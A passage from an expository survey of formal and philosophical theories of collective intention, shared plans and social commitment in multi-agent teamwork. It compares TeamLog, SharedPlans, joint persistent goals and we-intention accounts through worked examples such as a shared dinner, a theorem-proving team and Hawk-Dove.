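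The initiator then persuades each member i to adopt two intentions, I_i φ and I_i MI_G φ. Their conversation follows rules adapted from the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, under which the initiator asserts and asks questions while the other agent concedes or challenges. To win agreement, the initiator relies on the rule that an agent will intend φ if it intends ψ, believes that achieving φ would help to achieve ψ, and prefers φ to the other ways of doing so.

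In the example, a partner concedes that it intends to earn good money and that arranging the trip would help, but objects that a simpler holiday for another family would pay better. The initiator shows that publicity from the Australian trip will bring in profits later, and the partner gives in. Dignum and colleagues say that persuading the partner to adopt the second intention works the same way, though they do not give that dialogue. It would be harder to conduct, because the partner would need some reason to care about what the other partners want.

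Once every member intends both φ and MI_G φ, EI_G(φ ∧ MI_G φ) is true, and MI_G φ follows by the fixed-point axiom. Ten members need twenty intentions in total, because MI_G φ already contains all the levels of intentions about intentions. The initiator can approach the members in any order. The first to agree intends a mutual intention that will not exist until the last one agrees.

The agents in this dialogue are easy to persuade, since each adopts any intention the initiator asks it to adopt unless it already intends the opposite. An agent might retract the beliefs it has conceded once the dialogue ends, so the initiator can assume the agent holds them only until then. The procedure therefore works only if the first agent has not changed its mind by the time the last one agrees. Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that their dialogues take more time and reasoning than Contract Net, a fixed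 protocol in which agents compete for well-described tasks.

### Announcing the result

Persuasion produces the mutual intention, but an announcement is needed to create the mutual belief that this intention exists. Dignum and colleagues assume that the initiator can address the whole group at once, because messages between pairs of agents may get lost or arrive late.

The announcement works under the same condition as the dispatcher's announcement of the bridge closure. Every member must hear it, trust the initiator, and take for granted that the others do too. An announcement to people in one room would normally meet this condition. Separate e-mails would meet it only if all the members already assumed that every such e-mail arrives and convinces its reader.

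In *Awareness as a vital ingredient of teamwork*, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge summarise their two-broadcast procedure for agents on a network. Let ψ be the proposition the group is to believe, in this case MI_G φ.

1. The initiator sends ψ to every member, using a protocol such as TCP that confirms delivery, until it knows that everyone believes ψ.
2. The initiator sends every member the message that they mutually believe ψ.

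The second message is not yet true when the initiator sends it, but it becomes true once every member believes it, because E_G C_G ψ implies C_G ψ in KD45. The procedure requires reliable delivery, and the members must trust the initiator, know about the procedure, and keep the relevant beliefs until it ends.

An initiator that has misjudged one of the members cannot create a false mutual belief in this way, because a member that does not intend φ is aware of this and will not believe the announcement. The other members may still believe it, so it would be sensible for the initiator to invite objections.

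### Stronger and weaker versions

Some teams have more than mutual belief and others have less, so Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge let designers replace C_G in the definition with another degree of awareness, from none to common knowledge.

Dunin-Kȩplicz illustrates the strong end of this range with two violinists who have studied together and considered giving a concert. Later each comes to intend that they play the solo parts of Bach's Double Concerto. They talk about it and start practising, and by then they have a collective intention. When Carnegie Hall plans a Christmas Eve concert that includes the piece, they narrow their intention to playing there. They are chosen as the soloists and sign the contract together, which gives them common knowledge of their mutual intention. They can also point to the contract if anyone questions their intention.

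At the weaker end, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge describe two people who must act together to save a third. A storm makes it almost impossible to talk, but each sees the other running towards the victim and concludes that they have a mutual intention. They then have MI_G φ ∧ E_G MI_G φ. General belief ensures that both are right about the mutual intention, by the argument given above for mutual belief. It does not ensure that either thinks the other has noticed, so one might still hang back, expecting the other to do the same. The rescuers also infer rather too much from what they see, since someone who runs towards a victim evidently intends a rescue but may not have thought about what the other rescuer intends. Shared training might justify the inference.

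*Collective intentions* also contains a version for teams that can barely communicate but still have to cooperate. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge explain that its members do not yet mutually believe that they have a mutual intention, but mutually intend to establish this belief. One can express the idea as follows:

MI_G φ ∧ MI_G C_G MI_G φ

This formula does not require the agents to have beliefs about each other's intentions. If the two mathematicians satisfied it, 1 would have a reason to contact 2 even though 1 thinks 2 is not interested. Rescuers who satisfied the formula would similarly have a reason to report to each other as soon as the radio works again.

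### Can one agent intend another's intention?

People normally intend to do things themselves. A laboratory can intend to hire a mathematician, but it seems to be up to her whether she intends to prove a theorem. If intending something means deciding it, I_1 I_2 φ (agent 1 intends that agent 2 intend φ) makes little sense.

The intention operator has a broader meaning in this logic. Dignum and colleagues treat an intended proposition as a state of affairs that the agent aims for, however it comes about. Another agent's intention is such a state of affairs, and the initiator can bring it about in an ordinary way, by persuasion. According to *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Bratman also relies on the content of ordinary intentions to explain cooperation.

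This answer is less satisfying for the other members. A hotel in the travel example may never deal with the airline, so it is unclear what it would mean for the hotel to intend that the airline intend the trip. Presumably the hotel would try to change the airline's mind if it learned that the airline was losing interest. But no axiom requires this, because none connects intentions with actions.

Mutual intention is stronger than ordinary intention even in a group of one. If i has a mutual intention with itself to achieve φ, it must intend to intend φ, but the axioms allow an agent to intend φ without intending to intend it. A joint persistent goal, by contrast, reduces to an ordinary persistent goal when the team has one member. The discrepancy disappears if intentions obey KD45, which Dunin-Kȩplicz's slides give in place of the papers' weaker logic, because axiom 4 would yield I_i φ → I_i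 I_i φ. But axiom 5 would also make every agent intend to lack each intention that it lacks, so a driver with no plans to stop for coffee would intend to have no such plans. The weaker logic therefore seems preferable.

Human members may also find the nesting difficult. After reviewing psychological experiments, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge advise designers of mixed teams to assume that people reason correctly about at most two levels of other people's beliefs, as in "you do not know that I know". If intentions have a similar limit, a person could hardly hold each level of a mutual intention as a separate thought, but might well have the single intention that everyone in the group be fully behind the goal.

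### What else the group intends

Collective intention inherits logical omniscience from the operators that define it, so even the rival laboratories collectively intend the tautology that someone either has or has not proved the theorem. Since a collective intention is supposed to make a group a team, anyone applying the definition has to disregard such trivial goals.

Side effects that the members merely foresee are less of a problem. Researchers who mutually believe that their proof will embarrass a colleague can collectively intend the proof without collectively intending the embarrassment, just as the dental patient can intend the filling without intending the pain.

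One member's private plans do not become intentions of the group. If a researcher intends a proof and intends that it should earn her a promotion, she also intends the promotion. But the others need not intend it, so the group need not have a mutual intention to get her promoted.

### Compared with a joint persistent goal

A group can satisfy Levesque and colleagues' definition without satisfying this one, and vice versa. Suppose each of the rival laboratories will keep working until it learns that someone has proved or refuted the theorem, and would publish either result at once to claim the credit. If the laboratories mutually believe all this, they have a joint persistent goal of getting the theorem proved, since each wants a proof and would want the other to know as soon as it had settled the question. But they have no collective intention, because neither wants the other to keep trying.

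Suppose the two drivers in the convoy collectively intend to get b home, but b then recognises the way and loses interest in the joint trip. Once b no longer intends it, the mutual intention ends, and so does the collective intention. Driver b has no duty to tell a, who may go on believing that the collective intention exists. A joint persistent goal does not allow b to drop out without telling a.

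Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge write that a collective intention must last long enough for the team to do its work, but their definition describes a single moment and contains nothing to make the intention last. They leave time out deliberately and say that designers can combine their definitions of group attitudes with different logics of time.

Adding time would again require something like a weak goal. Requiring the collective intention to last until the members mutually believe that they have achieved the goal or cannot achieve it would fail for the same reason as the first attempt to define a joint persistent goal.

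## Adding a plan and commitments to carry it out

A group can collectively intend something without knowing how to do it. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, describe two people, Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner together. Suppose they own one lasagna pan, and Kate is about to use it for spinach squares while Dan is counting on it for the main course. They may still collectively intend to make dinner, since that intention doesn't involve the pan. Some theories therefore hold that collaboration requires a shared plan as well as a shared goal.

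The philosophical model is Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity. Grosz and Hunsberger quote its central condition in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*: each participant intends that "we" perform the joint action "in accordance with and because of" our intentions and "meshing subplans" of those intentions. If Kate and Dan are making dinner and Kate plans to trick Dan into chopping the vegetables, she does not intend that they make dinner because of his intention as well as hers. If she means to use the pan regardless of his plans, she does not intend their subplans to mesh.

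Subplans mesh when the participants can carry them all out together. They can differ, and they need not exist yet. Kate and Dan can disagree about the menu at first, as long as each intends that their subplans eventually mesh. Bratman also expects the participants to respond to one another and support one another's efforts. He does not require an initial agreement or any mutual obligation, since he thinks that people sometimes start cooperating spontaneously.

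### SharedPlans

The SharedPlans theory turns similar ideas into a specification for computer agents. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner published the first version in 1990 to explain how two agents plan together. They started from Martha Pollack's definition of one agent's plan for an action α. Under this definition, the agent believes that it can do each of certain smaller actions and that doing them would amount to doing α. It also intends to do each of them, and to do α by doing them. Grosz and Sidner extended the definition to two agents by adding mutual belief and actions by both.

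Their version assumed that every joint action breaks down directly into actions of single agents. It also gave neither agent a commitment to the other's success, and it had no detailed account of agents who do not yet know the whole method. Grosz and Kraus rebuilt the theory to remove these limitations. Grosz and Hunsberger later summarised what a group needs in order to have a SharedPlan for α:

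1. Each member intends that the group do α.
2. The members mutually believe in a recipe for α, which may be incomplete.
3. Individual members or subgroups have plans for the parts of the recipe.
4. The members intend that whoever has taken on a part succeed in it.
5. If the plan is incomplete, the members are committed to making the remaining decisions together.

A recipe for an action α is a set of actions and constraints such that doing those actions under those constraints amounts to doing α. The actions may have recipes of their own, so a complete recipe forms a tree. Its leaves are basic actions, which an agent can perform at will in the right circumstances.

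The list uses two kinds of intention: intending to do something and intending that something be the case. An agent can intend to do only its own actions, and only if it believes it can do them. Grosz and Kraus admit that this belief condition is too strong and would prefer a probability threshold, but had not found a suitable way to compute with one. Only an intention to do something commits the agent to working out the means. Kate, who intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, has no need to study lasagna recipes.

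Her intention still affects what she does. One axiom prevents an agent from holding two intentions that it believes to conflict. Three more produce helpful behaviour:

- If Kate intends that p, does not believe that p holds, and believes that she can bring it about, she will consider doing so.
- She will also consider doing something that enables another agent to bring p about. For example, she might phone a friend who can collect Dan's child so that Dan is free to cook.
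- Within a SharedPlan, she will consider helping Dan with his part if this reduces her own overall cost of the group's activity by enough to be worthwhile.

In all three cases, she only considers acting. She then has to check the new intention against those she already has.

These axioms allow an intention about someone else's success to lead to action. Mutual intention in the logic of Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge lacks this connection, so it was unclear what a hotel would do differently because it intended that an airline intend the trip. SharedPlans also does not require an infinite series of intentions about intentions, although its mutual beliefs still have infinitely many levels.

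Adding a plan and commitments makes the theory much larger, with separate definitions for full and partial plans, for individuals and groups, and for several kinds of ability. Grosz and Kraus do not define "intending that" in simpler terms, and they leave the proofs of soundness and completeness for further study.

### Making dinner

Kate and Dan decide that Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Both have to know this division of the work, and both have to know the recipe for the dessert. Only Dan needs to know how he will make the lasagna. Writing Plan_D(R) for "Dan has a full plan to make lasagna by recipe R", the two requirements are:

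- ∃R Plan_D(R): there is a particular recipe that Dan plans to use.
- C_{K,D} ∃R Plan_D(R): Kate and Dan mutually believe that there is some such recipe.

The second formula can hold even if Kate cannot name the recipe. Kate and Dan must also mutually believe that some recipe would actually let Dan succeed. This is a separate condition, since Kate might think that Dan could make lasagna although he doubts it himself, or that he is confident but has a bad recipe.

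The conflict over the pan shows why the fourth item in the list is necessary. Kate's intention that the two of them make dinner does not stop her from taking the pan, because Dan could make spaghetti instead. But she also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. Once she realises that spinach squares would prevent this, she cannot intend to make them, and may choose mushroom puffs instead.

If Dan's recipe needs mushrooms and Kate does not know this, she may intend to use all the mushrooms in the house. The axiom against conflicting intentions does not help, because it covers only conflicts the agent believes exist. Kate and Dan could exchange every detail of their recipes, but Grosz and Kraus consider this impractical for agents in general. They suggest that designers base how much agents must disclose on how much damage an unforeseen conflict would do. SharedPlans thus guarantees that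 members will not knowingly adopt conflicting subplans, but it does not guarantee that their subplans mesh.

A group usually has only a partial plan. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or the two may not have decided who will whip the cream. Grosz and Kraus count a group as having a SharedPlan if it has a full plan, or if it has a partial plan together with a full plan for completing it. They explain, for the case of a single agent, that if the second plan could also be partial, the agent could keep planning to plan without ever getting started. The second plan can be simple, such as Kate's plan to find a recipe by calling her mother or looking in a cookbook.

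Dan can also get help from outside the group. In one variation, he offers Tony an evening of child care in return for making the noodles. Dan must believe that this offer will get Tony to make them, and he must intend to make the offer. He must also intend that Tony be able to make the noodles, so he cannot knowingly get in Tony's way. Tony has no corresponding commitment to the success of the lasagna, and Grosz and Kraus use this asymmetry to distinguish contracting from collaboration.

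Whether the plan is full or partial, the members must mutually believe that they all intend the group to succeed. With a full plan, they also mutually believe that a particular recipe would accomplish the joint action, while with a partial plan they may mutually believe only that such a recipe exists. Their other mutual beliefs depend on what has happened to each part of the plan.

| State of a part | What the group mutually believes about it |
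|---|---|
| A member has a full plan for it | The member intends to do it, is able to, and has a full plan; the others intend that the member be able to do it |
| A member has only a partial plan for it | The member intends to do it and is able to; the others intend that the member be able to do it |
| The group will use an outside contractor | A certain action by a member will get the contractor to do it, and that member intends this action; everyone intends that the contractor be able to do the part |
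| Nobody has taken it on | Some member or subgroup could do it, or the group could contract it out; everyone is considering a commitment to one of these |

### How group decisions bind the members

A partial plan has to change, and the members must change it together. Grosz and Hunsberger consider two people who both intend that they make dinner tonight. One then decides to make it at Martha's house, and the other at Larry's. Each has filled in a missing detail sensibly, but they no longer have a coherent plan.

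Luke Hunsberger recognised this gap in SharedPlans while building agents to its specification. The theory committed agents to reaching decisions together, but did not explain what reaching one involved, or require them to revise their intentions afterwards. Grosz and Hunsberger add two conditions on the intentions "that we do α":

- At any time, the members' intentions about the joint activity must have the same content.
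- Members may change these intentions only in accordance with decisions of the group.

A group's decisions determine what its members are obliged to intend. Suppose some musicians agree to play a concert on Friday. Each must then intend that the group play it. If they choose to travel by rented van, each must also intend that someone drive the van. If they then give the job to Bob, each must intend that Bob be the driver. Bob must also intend to drive, and the others must intend that he be able to.

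Assigning a task also delegates the decisions about how to do it. Bob can choose the route without consulting the others, because his intention to drive concerns his own action. If the musicians give a job to a subgroup, its members have to decide together how to do it, but need not ask the rest of the band.

The theory leaves open how the group decides. The group could require unanimous consent, auction the jobs, or follow a leader, though the others must still adjust their intentions to match the leader's choices. Programs need an exact procedure. According to Grosz and Hunsberger, the specification of that procedure must state which contributions each agent can make and when, which combinations of contributions produce a decision, and how all the members learn of the decision.

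Bratman puts the coordination into the content of each person's intention, which has to mention everyone's intentions and subplans. Grosz and Hunsberger keep the content simple, "that we do α", and put the coordination into a rule for changing that content. Their approach makes it easier to reuse a planning program designed for a single agent, and a separate component can handle proposals and votes.

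Their first condition seems too strict for agents that communicate by slow messages. Grosz and Hunsberger allow procedures in which members learn of a decision at different times, as long as everyone can eventually verify it, so some members will update their intentions before others. Read literally, the condition implies that the group stops collaborating until everyone has updated. A designer would presumably have to tolerate brief differences in members' intentions. The obligations also do not guarantee that agents will update their intentions, since Grosz and Hunsberger say only that agents "typically" do.

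### Social commitment

In TeamLog, the plan comes in at a later stage. A team first forms a collective intention, then makes a plan, and finally its members promise one another to carry out the parts. These promises are social commitments. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge define agent i's social commitment to agent j to perform an action α as follows:

Comm(i, j, α) ↔ I_i α ∧ Goal_j done(i, α) ∧ C_{i,j}(I_i α ∧ Goal_j done(i, α))

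Here I_i α means that i intends to do α, and done(i, α) means that i has just done it. In words, i intends to do α, j wants i to do it, and the two mutually believe both these facts. The first two conditions come from Cristiano Castelfranchi's work. Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge added the third because they think that a commitment between two agents requires both to be aware of it. In a later paper, they allow designers to replace the mutual belief with a weaker or stronger form of awareness.

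An agent that has a social commitment believes that it has one, because the definition includes mutual belief. But an agent can also believe that a commitment exists when it does not, if the announcement was lost in transit.

Under this definition, a social commitment is weaker than a promise. Suppose a mathematician intends to check a colleague's proof out of curiosity, the colleague wants it checked, and both are fully aware of these facts. The mathematician then has a social commitment to the colleague without having promised anything. The definition also allows the mathematician to lose interest tomorrow, which would end the commitment. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge acknowledge that they leave out obligation and the usual causal link, in which one agent takes on a task because the other wants it done.

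### From a plan to a collective commitment

Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge illustrate a plan with a team of three agents who collectively intend to prove a theorem. Agent l proves lemmas, t proves the theorem from the lemmas, and c checks proofs. They identify two lemmas they need and agree on the following plan P, in which a semicolon means "and then" and ∥ means "at the same time":

- First: ((proveL1, l); (proveL2, l)) ∥ (proveTh, t)
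- Then: (checkL1, c); (checkL2, c); (checkTh, c)

So l proves the two lemmas in turn while t derives the theorem from them, and c then checks all three proofs.

Write cons(φ, P) for "carrying out P successfully leads to φ". The core of a collective commitment to achieve φ by plan P is:

MI_G φ ∧ cons(φ, P) ∧ ⋀_{α∈P} ⋁_{i,j∈G} Comm(i, j, α)

The symbol ⋀ stands for "for every action α in the plan" and ⋁ for "there are members i and j such that". The formula means that the group mutually intends φ, the plan would achieve φ, and for every action in the plan, some member has a social commitment to a member of the group to perform it. For each condition, a designer can also require the group to be aware that it holds and can adjust the degree of awareness, as with collective intention. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge compare these settings to the knobs on a sound system.

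The second condition requires the plan to work, not just that the members believe it will. Suppose the drivers in a convoy agree on a route home that leads to the wrong town. Even if they have made every promise in public, they have no collective commitment to get home by that route, though they mutually believe they do. SharedPlans requires only mutual belief that the recipe is good, so a team with a mistaken recipe can still have a SharedPlan. This weaker condition seems better for describing what a team is doing, since people with a bad map can cooperate as closely as people with a good one. The stricter condition is more useful for a designer checking whether a system will succeed.

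### Knowing who has promised what

A group can be aware of its members' promises in two ways:

- Detailed awareness: ⋀_{α∈P} ⋁_{i,j∈G} C_G Comm(i, j, α)
- Global awareness: C_G (⋀_{α∈P} ⋁_{i,j∈G} Comm(i, j, α))

With detailed awareness, the group mutually believes, for each part of the plan, that a particular member has promised another to do it. With global awareness, the group mutually believes only that every part has someone responsible for it. Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge compare the difference to a detective story, where it may take the whole book to get from believing that somebody murdered the victim to believing that a particular suspect did.

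Detailed awareness implies global awareness. If the group mutually believes that c has promised t to check the theorem, it also mutually believes that someone has promised someone to check it. If it has such a belief about every part of the plan, it mutually believes that all the parts are covered.

The converse fails. Suppose everyone knows about all the promises except the one to check the proof of the theorem, which t and c arranged between themselves. The plan names c for this job, but the formula for social commitments does not refer to the names in the plan, so it would also be true if t had promised to check the proof. Agent l knows that t and c sometimes swap jobs.

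| World | Promise to check the theorem | l's belief arrows go to | t's and c's belief arrows go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | c to t | w1, w2 | w1 |
| w2 | t to c | w1, w2 | w2 |

In both worlds, someone has promised to check the theorem, so the group mutually believes that this part is covered. But at w1, l considers both worlds possible. Therefore l does not believe that c has made the promise, because c has not made it in w2, or that t has, because t has not made it in w1. The group has global awareness but not detailed awareness.

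This may be enough for l, who can work on the lemmas and trust that someone will check the final proof. Not knowing who the checker is becomes a disadvantage if l finds a mistake in the theorem's statement and needs to warn them.

### Five grades of commitment

No single grade of collective commitment suits every organisation, so Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge define five. They use mutual belief wherever a grade requires awareness. In all five, the plan would achieve the goal, and every part of the plan is backed by a social commitment.

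| Grade | Collective intention | Mutual belief that the plan works | Mutual belief about the promises | Suitable organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Yes | Yes | Who has promised what to whom | A small company whose team members are all shareholders |
| Strong | Yes | Yes | Every part is covered | A company with one or more leaders and separate sub-teams |
| Weak | Yes | No | Every part is covered | A multinational with a planning department |
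| Team | Yes | No | None | A company that places limited trust in its employees |
| Distributed | No | No | None | A company that gives secret work to outside contractors |

The mathematicians have a robust commitment if they make all their promises in front of one another. Such a team can work without a leader, because everyone knows who is responsible for what. In a company with sub-teams, employees might make their promises only to their own leaders, which saves communication. With a weak commitment, a planner may be the only one who believes the plan will work, but everyone still knows the goal and believes that somebody has taken on each part. With a team commitment, employees know the goal and who belongs to the team, but may know nothing about their colleagues' tasks.

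A group with a robust or strong commitment mutually believes that it has one. This does not hold for the weaker grades. In a group with a weak commitment, for example, members may have no opinion on whether the plan works, and so cannot tell whether the group meets the definition.

### Why the spies are not a team

Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge contrast the mathematicians with a group of spies whose work serves the goal of locating Mr. X. One mastermind designed the plan and tells each spy only what they need to know for their job. One spy might photograph the visitors to a certain hotel and another might copy a list of train passengers, neither knowing what the information is for. The spies may not even know who else is involved.

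The plan can still be good, and each spy can have a social commitment to the mastermind because the spy intends to take the photographs, the mastermind wants them taken, and both know this. The spies therefore meet the two conditions for a distributed commitment if the mastermind counts as a member of the group, but not otherwise, because the definition requires the group to include both parties to each social commitment.

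The spies do not have a collective intention. Let φ be "we have located Mr. X". Agents in this logic are aware of their intentions, so a spy who has never heard of Mr. X and has no beliefs about intending to find him does not intend φ. Not everyone intends φ, then, so the group has no mutual intention. A team in TeamLog exists only as long as its mutual intention does, so the spies are not a team. Telling them about one another's tasks would not change this unless they also came to share the goal.

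This makes distributed commitment unusual among the types of collective commitment. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge describe it as the result of removing all three kinds of awareness, but their formula also drops the mutual intention, which removing awareness alone would leave in place. They still regard the spies as a case of cooperative problem solving, though an untypical one. The arrangement has practical advantages, since the spies hardly need to communicate and cannot betray colleagues they do not know.

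The spies have no SharedPlan either, because they don't intend that the group find Mr. X and have no mutually believed recipe for finding him. SharedPlans more naturally describes the mastermind as having an individual plan and contracting out its parts. Like Dan with the noodles, the mastermind intends that each contractor succeed, but the contractors don't intend that the mastermind succeed.

### When one member fails

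Suppose that c falls ill and cannot check the proofs. A joint persistent goal of proving the theorem would not require c to tell the others, because it requires reports only about the goal itself, and the theorem may still be provable. If the three jointly intended to carry out this particular plan, c would have to tell the others that the plan had become impossible. Their commitment to it would then end, and the definition does not specify how they should find a replacement.

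With a SharedPlan, the plan becomes partial again. The group still intends to prove the theorem, and its members remain committed to completing the plan, so they have to find another checker or change the recipe. Agents l and t also intended that c be able to do the checking. If one of them can remove the obstacle, perhaps by checking the easier proofs, the axioms require that agent to consider doing so. They also require c to consider telling the others, if c believes that this would allow someone else to take over. A joint persistent goal would go further and firmly commit c to telling them.

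Under Grosz and Hunsberger's rules, t cannot decide alone to take over the checking, because giving the job to someone else requires a group decision. If c recovers and only needs a different method of checking, c can choose one without a group decision.

In TeamLog, the collective commitment ends when c no longer intends to do the checking. The collective intention can survive, since c may still want the theorem proved and want the others to want it. The team can then build a new commitment on the same intention. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge recommend changing the plan as little as possible, and argue that replacing a few promises between pairs of agents is often enough. They contrast this with a theory by Wooldridge and Jennings in which the whole team must replan. However, TeamLog's definition does not require c to tell anyone about the illness, so t may go on believing that c's promise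 stands.

How much a repair requires depends on the grade of commitment. In a robust commitment, if t promises c to do the checking instead, the whole team must come to mutually believe that t has made this promise. A SharedPlan similarly requires the group to mutually believe, for each assigned part, of a particular member that it intends to do that part. In a strong commitment, t and c can sometimes make the repair without telling the rest of the team. If l never hears about the illness, l goes on believing that every part is covered, which is true again once t has taken over.

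The quiet repair works only when the two agents who know about the problem can solve it themselves. If they need l's help, or if nobody knows who made the broken promise, a leader has to step in. With a weak commitment, the planner also has to check that the altered plan still leads to the goal, since the others may not understand the plan well enough to judge. Among the spies, only the mastermind can make repairs. If one of them is arrested, the others may never learn that this person was on the team and needs replacing.

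## Whether a collective intention is enough for collaboration

In TeamLog, a group is a team from the moment it has a collective intention, even if it has no plan yet. Saget and Guyomard say there is no agreed definition of collaboration, and similarly propose that agents are collaborating as soon as they share a collective intention. They needed this addition because the dialogue model they were extending treats speaking and understanding as separate individual acts, and assumes that every utterance has its intended effect immediately.

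They define mutual belief but not collective intention, explaining only that i and j have one "on i's point of view". Since i could be wrong about j, presumably they share the intention only if each has it from its own point of view. Beyond that, whether the criterion works depends on how collective intention is defined. If the criterion is right, no group that satisfies the definition should merely be acting side by side.

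### Doing one's part

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller published an influential definition in 1988. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an agent has a "we-intention" to perform a joint action X if it:

1. intends to do its part of X;
2. believes that the others will do their parts;
3. believes that the participants mutually believe that they have the opportunity to perform X.

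The last condition has the form B_i C_G ψ. This is a one-sided mutual belief, so an agent can have a we-intention that nobody else shares. In later work, Tuomela says agents have a joint intention when they all have the we-intention and mutually believe that they do. CI_G has the same structure, with mutual intention in place of the we-intentions.

John Searle objected to Tuomela and Miller's conditions in 1990 with a case retold in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig, 2007). The graduates of a business school have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, on which people help humanity by pursuing their own interests. Each graduate intends to help humanity in this way, without reference to anyone else. Each knows that the others intend the same, and that they know this about one another. They seem to meet the conditions, but they are not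 cooperating. Searle thinks they would be if they had made a pact on graduation day to help humanity by being selfish, even if they then behaved in the same way.

Searle concludes that no set of individual intentions and beliefs, including mutual beliefs, adds up to a we-intention. On his view, we-intentions are primitive, although only individuals have them. If Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours, Jones has in mind something like "we intend to make the sauce by means of me stirring". Jones could have this intention even if Smith did not exist.

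Tuomela and Miller could answer that the graduates are not doing their *parts* of anything. Critics reply that this makes the definition circular, since one must already know what a joint action is to say what counts as a part of one. Tuomela denies that the circle is vicious and says that the analysis is meant to clarify the notion of a we-intention, not to reduce it to something simpler. That may satisfy a philosopher, but a designer who wants to test whether programs are collaborating needs a definition that isn't circular. The joint persistent goal and CI_G avoid the circle because their goal can be any proposition, so they have to exclude the graduates in some other way.

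### The graduates and the two logics

Let φ be "humanity is better off", and let a and b be two of the graduates. Both intend φ, and they mutually believe this. They do not satisfy CI_G, however, because mutual intention fails at the second level. Since a acts without reference to anyone else, a does not intend that b intend φ, so I_a I_b φ is false.

Suppose the story changes slightly, so that each graduate thinks every additional follower of the theory helps humanity and would try to win back a classmate who was losing faith in it. The graduates could then intend one another's intentions at every level, and mutually believe this because they attended the same lectures. They would have a collective intention without any pact, but might still spend their careers trying to bankrupt one another.

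The weak-goal clause of the joint persistent goal might exclude the graduates. A graduate who decides that the theory is false has no particular wish to tell the others, so the weak mutual goal lapses too early. But under the 1990 definition, this matters only if somebody stops believing the theory. If the graduates stay convinced for life, and always mutually believe that they all want to help humanity, they have a joint persistent goal. The 1991 version also requires them to mutually believe that the weak mutual goal will last as long as it should. This excludes graduates who think a classmate might give up without telling the others, but not those who are certain that nobody will.

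Ludwig accepts Searle's example but not the conclusion that we-intentions are a special kind of intention. If you are pushing a car and a stranger starts pushing too, you acquire some new beliefs, but it is hard to believe that your intention becomes a different kind of intention. For Ludwig, the difference is in what people intend. Each must intend that they bring something about together, by a plan they share, as a result of all of them having this intention. The original graduates do not intend this. Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, also considers primitive we-intentions unnecessary and explains joint action by collective ends instead.

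Ludwig's requirement of a shared plan excludes a case of mutual deception. Two painters want to use the same brand of paint, but each thinks the other insists on a different one. Each secretly fills the other's can with the preferred brand. They both end up using it, as each intended, but they do not do so together intentionally. The joint persistent goal and CI_G also exclude the painters, because neither believes that the other wants the brand they are using. It is less clear that Ludwig's requirement excludes the graduates who encourage one another. Ludwig says that a shared plan can be as abstract as "reform campaign financing", and "let everyone pursue their own interests" is hardly more abstract.

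### Equilibria that look like teamwork

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that definitions like Tuomela and Miller's admit a much larger class of cases. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Gold and Sugden's main example is the game Hawk-Dove, in which two people compete for something valuable. A player who chooses dove offers to share it but backs down if the other tries to take it all. A player who chooses hawk demands all of it and is ready to fight. In each cell of the table, the first number is player 1's payoff.

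| | Player 2: dove | Player 2: hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: hawk** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Suppose everyone knows that people in player 1's position almost always choose hawk and people in player 2's position almost always choose dove. Player 1 then does best by choosing hawk, which yields 3 instead of 2, and player 2 does best by choosing dove, which yields 0 instead of −5. Each intends to do one half of the pair (hawk, dove), expects the other player to do the remaining half, and believes that the other player expects this. Under Tuomela and Miller's central conditions, both have a we-intention to bring about an outcome in which one player simply gives way to the other.

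The definition gives an even odder result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people fish the same waters and can each take a moderate or a large catch. Each does better with a large catch whatever the other does, but if both take one, the stock runs down and both are worse off than if they had taken moderate catches. The only equilibrium is for both to overfish, so the definition appears to treat overfishing as their joint project. Tuomela and Miller also require each person to act so that the group will succeed in the joint action. Gold and Sugden accept that this requirement may exclude overfishing, but they do not see how it excludes (hawk, dove). They raise the same objection against Searle, who relies on an unexplained notion of cooperation, and against Bratman's basic account.

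The joint persistent goal does not exclude the Hawk-Dove case if the players are certain about each other. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, agents have as goals whatever they are sure will happen, so the dental patient who is sure of pain has the pain as a goal. If both players are sure that player 1 will take everything, both have this as a goal, including player 2, who gets nothing. They mutually believe that it has not happened yet and that both have the goal, and this remains so until they both see the outcome, so every clause of the definition is true.

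CI_G does exclude it, because in TeamLog player 2 can expect to lose everything without intending to lose. Not everyone intends the outcome, so the case does not meet the first level of the definition. CI_G excludes the overfishing in the same way, since each person would prefer the other to hold back.

Equilibria that suit everyone are a harder case for CI_G. Consider two strangers approaching a junction from different roads, and let φ be "both cars have got through safely". Each driver intends φ. Each also wants the other to intend φ, since a reckless driver would endanger them both, and wants the other to want the same of them. In ordinary traffic, the drivers could have these intentions at every level and mutually believe that they do, which would give them a collective intention. They would also have a joint persistent goal, because both want φ until they can see that both cars are through.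 Yet Levesque and colleagues introduced ordinary traffic as the opposite of teamwork. One could say that the strangers do collaborate briefly on not crashing. Otherwise, the criterion needs a further condition.

### Team reasoning

Gold and Sugden propose to look at how people arrive at their intentions. Individuals in game theory ask "What should I do?", while members of a team can ask "What should we do?". Someone who reasons as a member of a group S argues as follows:

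1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S, treating it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants a certain quantity U to be as large as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that one combination of actions, A, makes U larger than any other does.
5. Therefore I should do my part of A.

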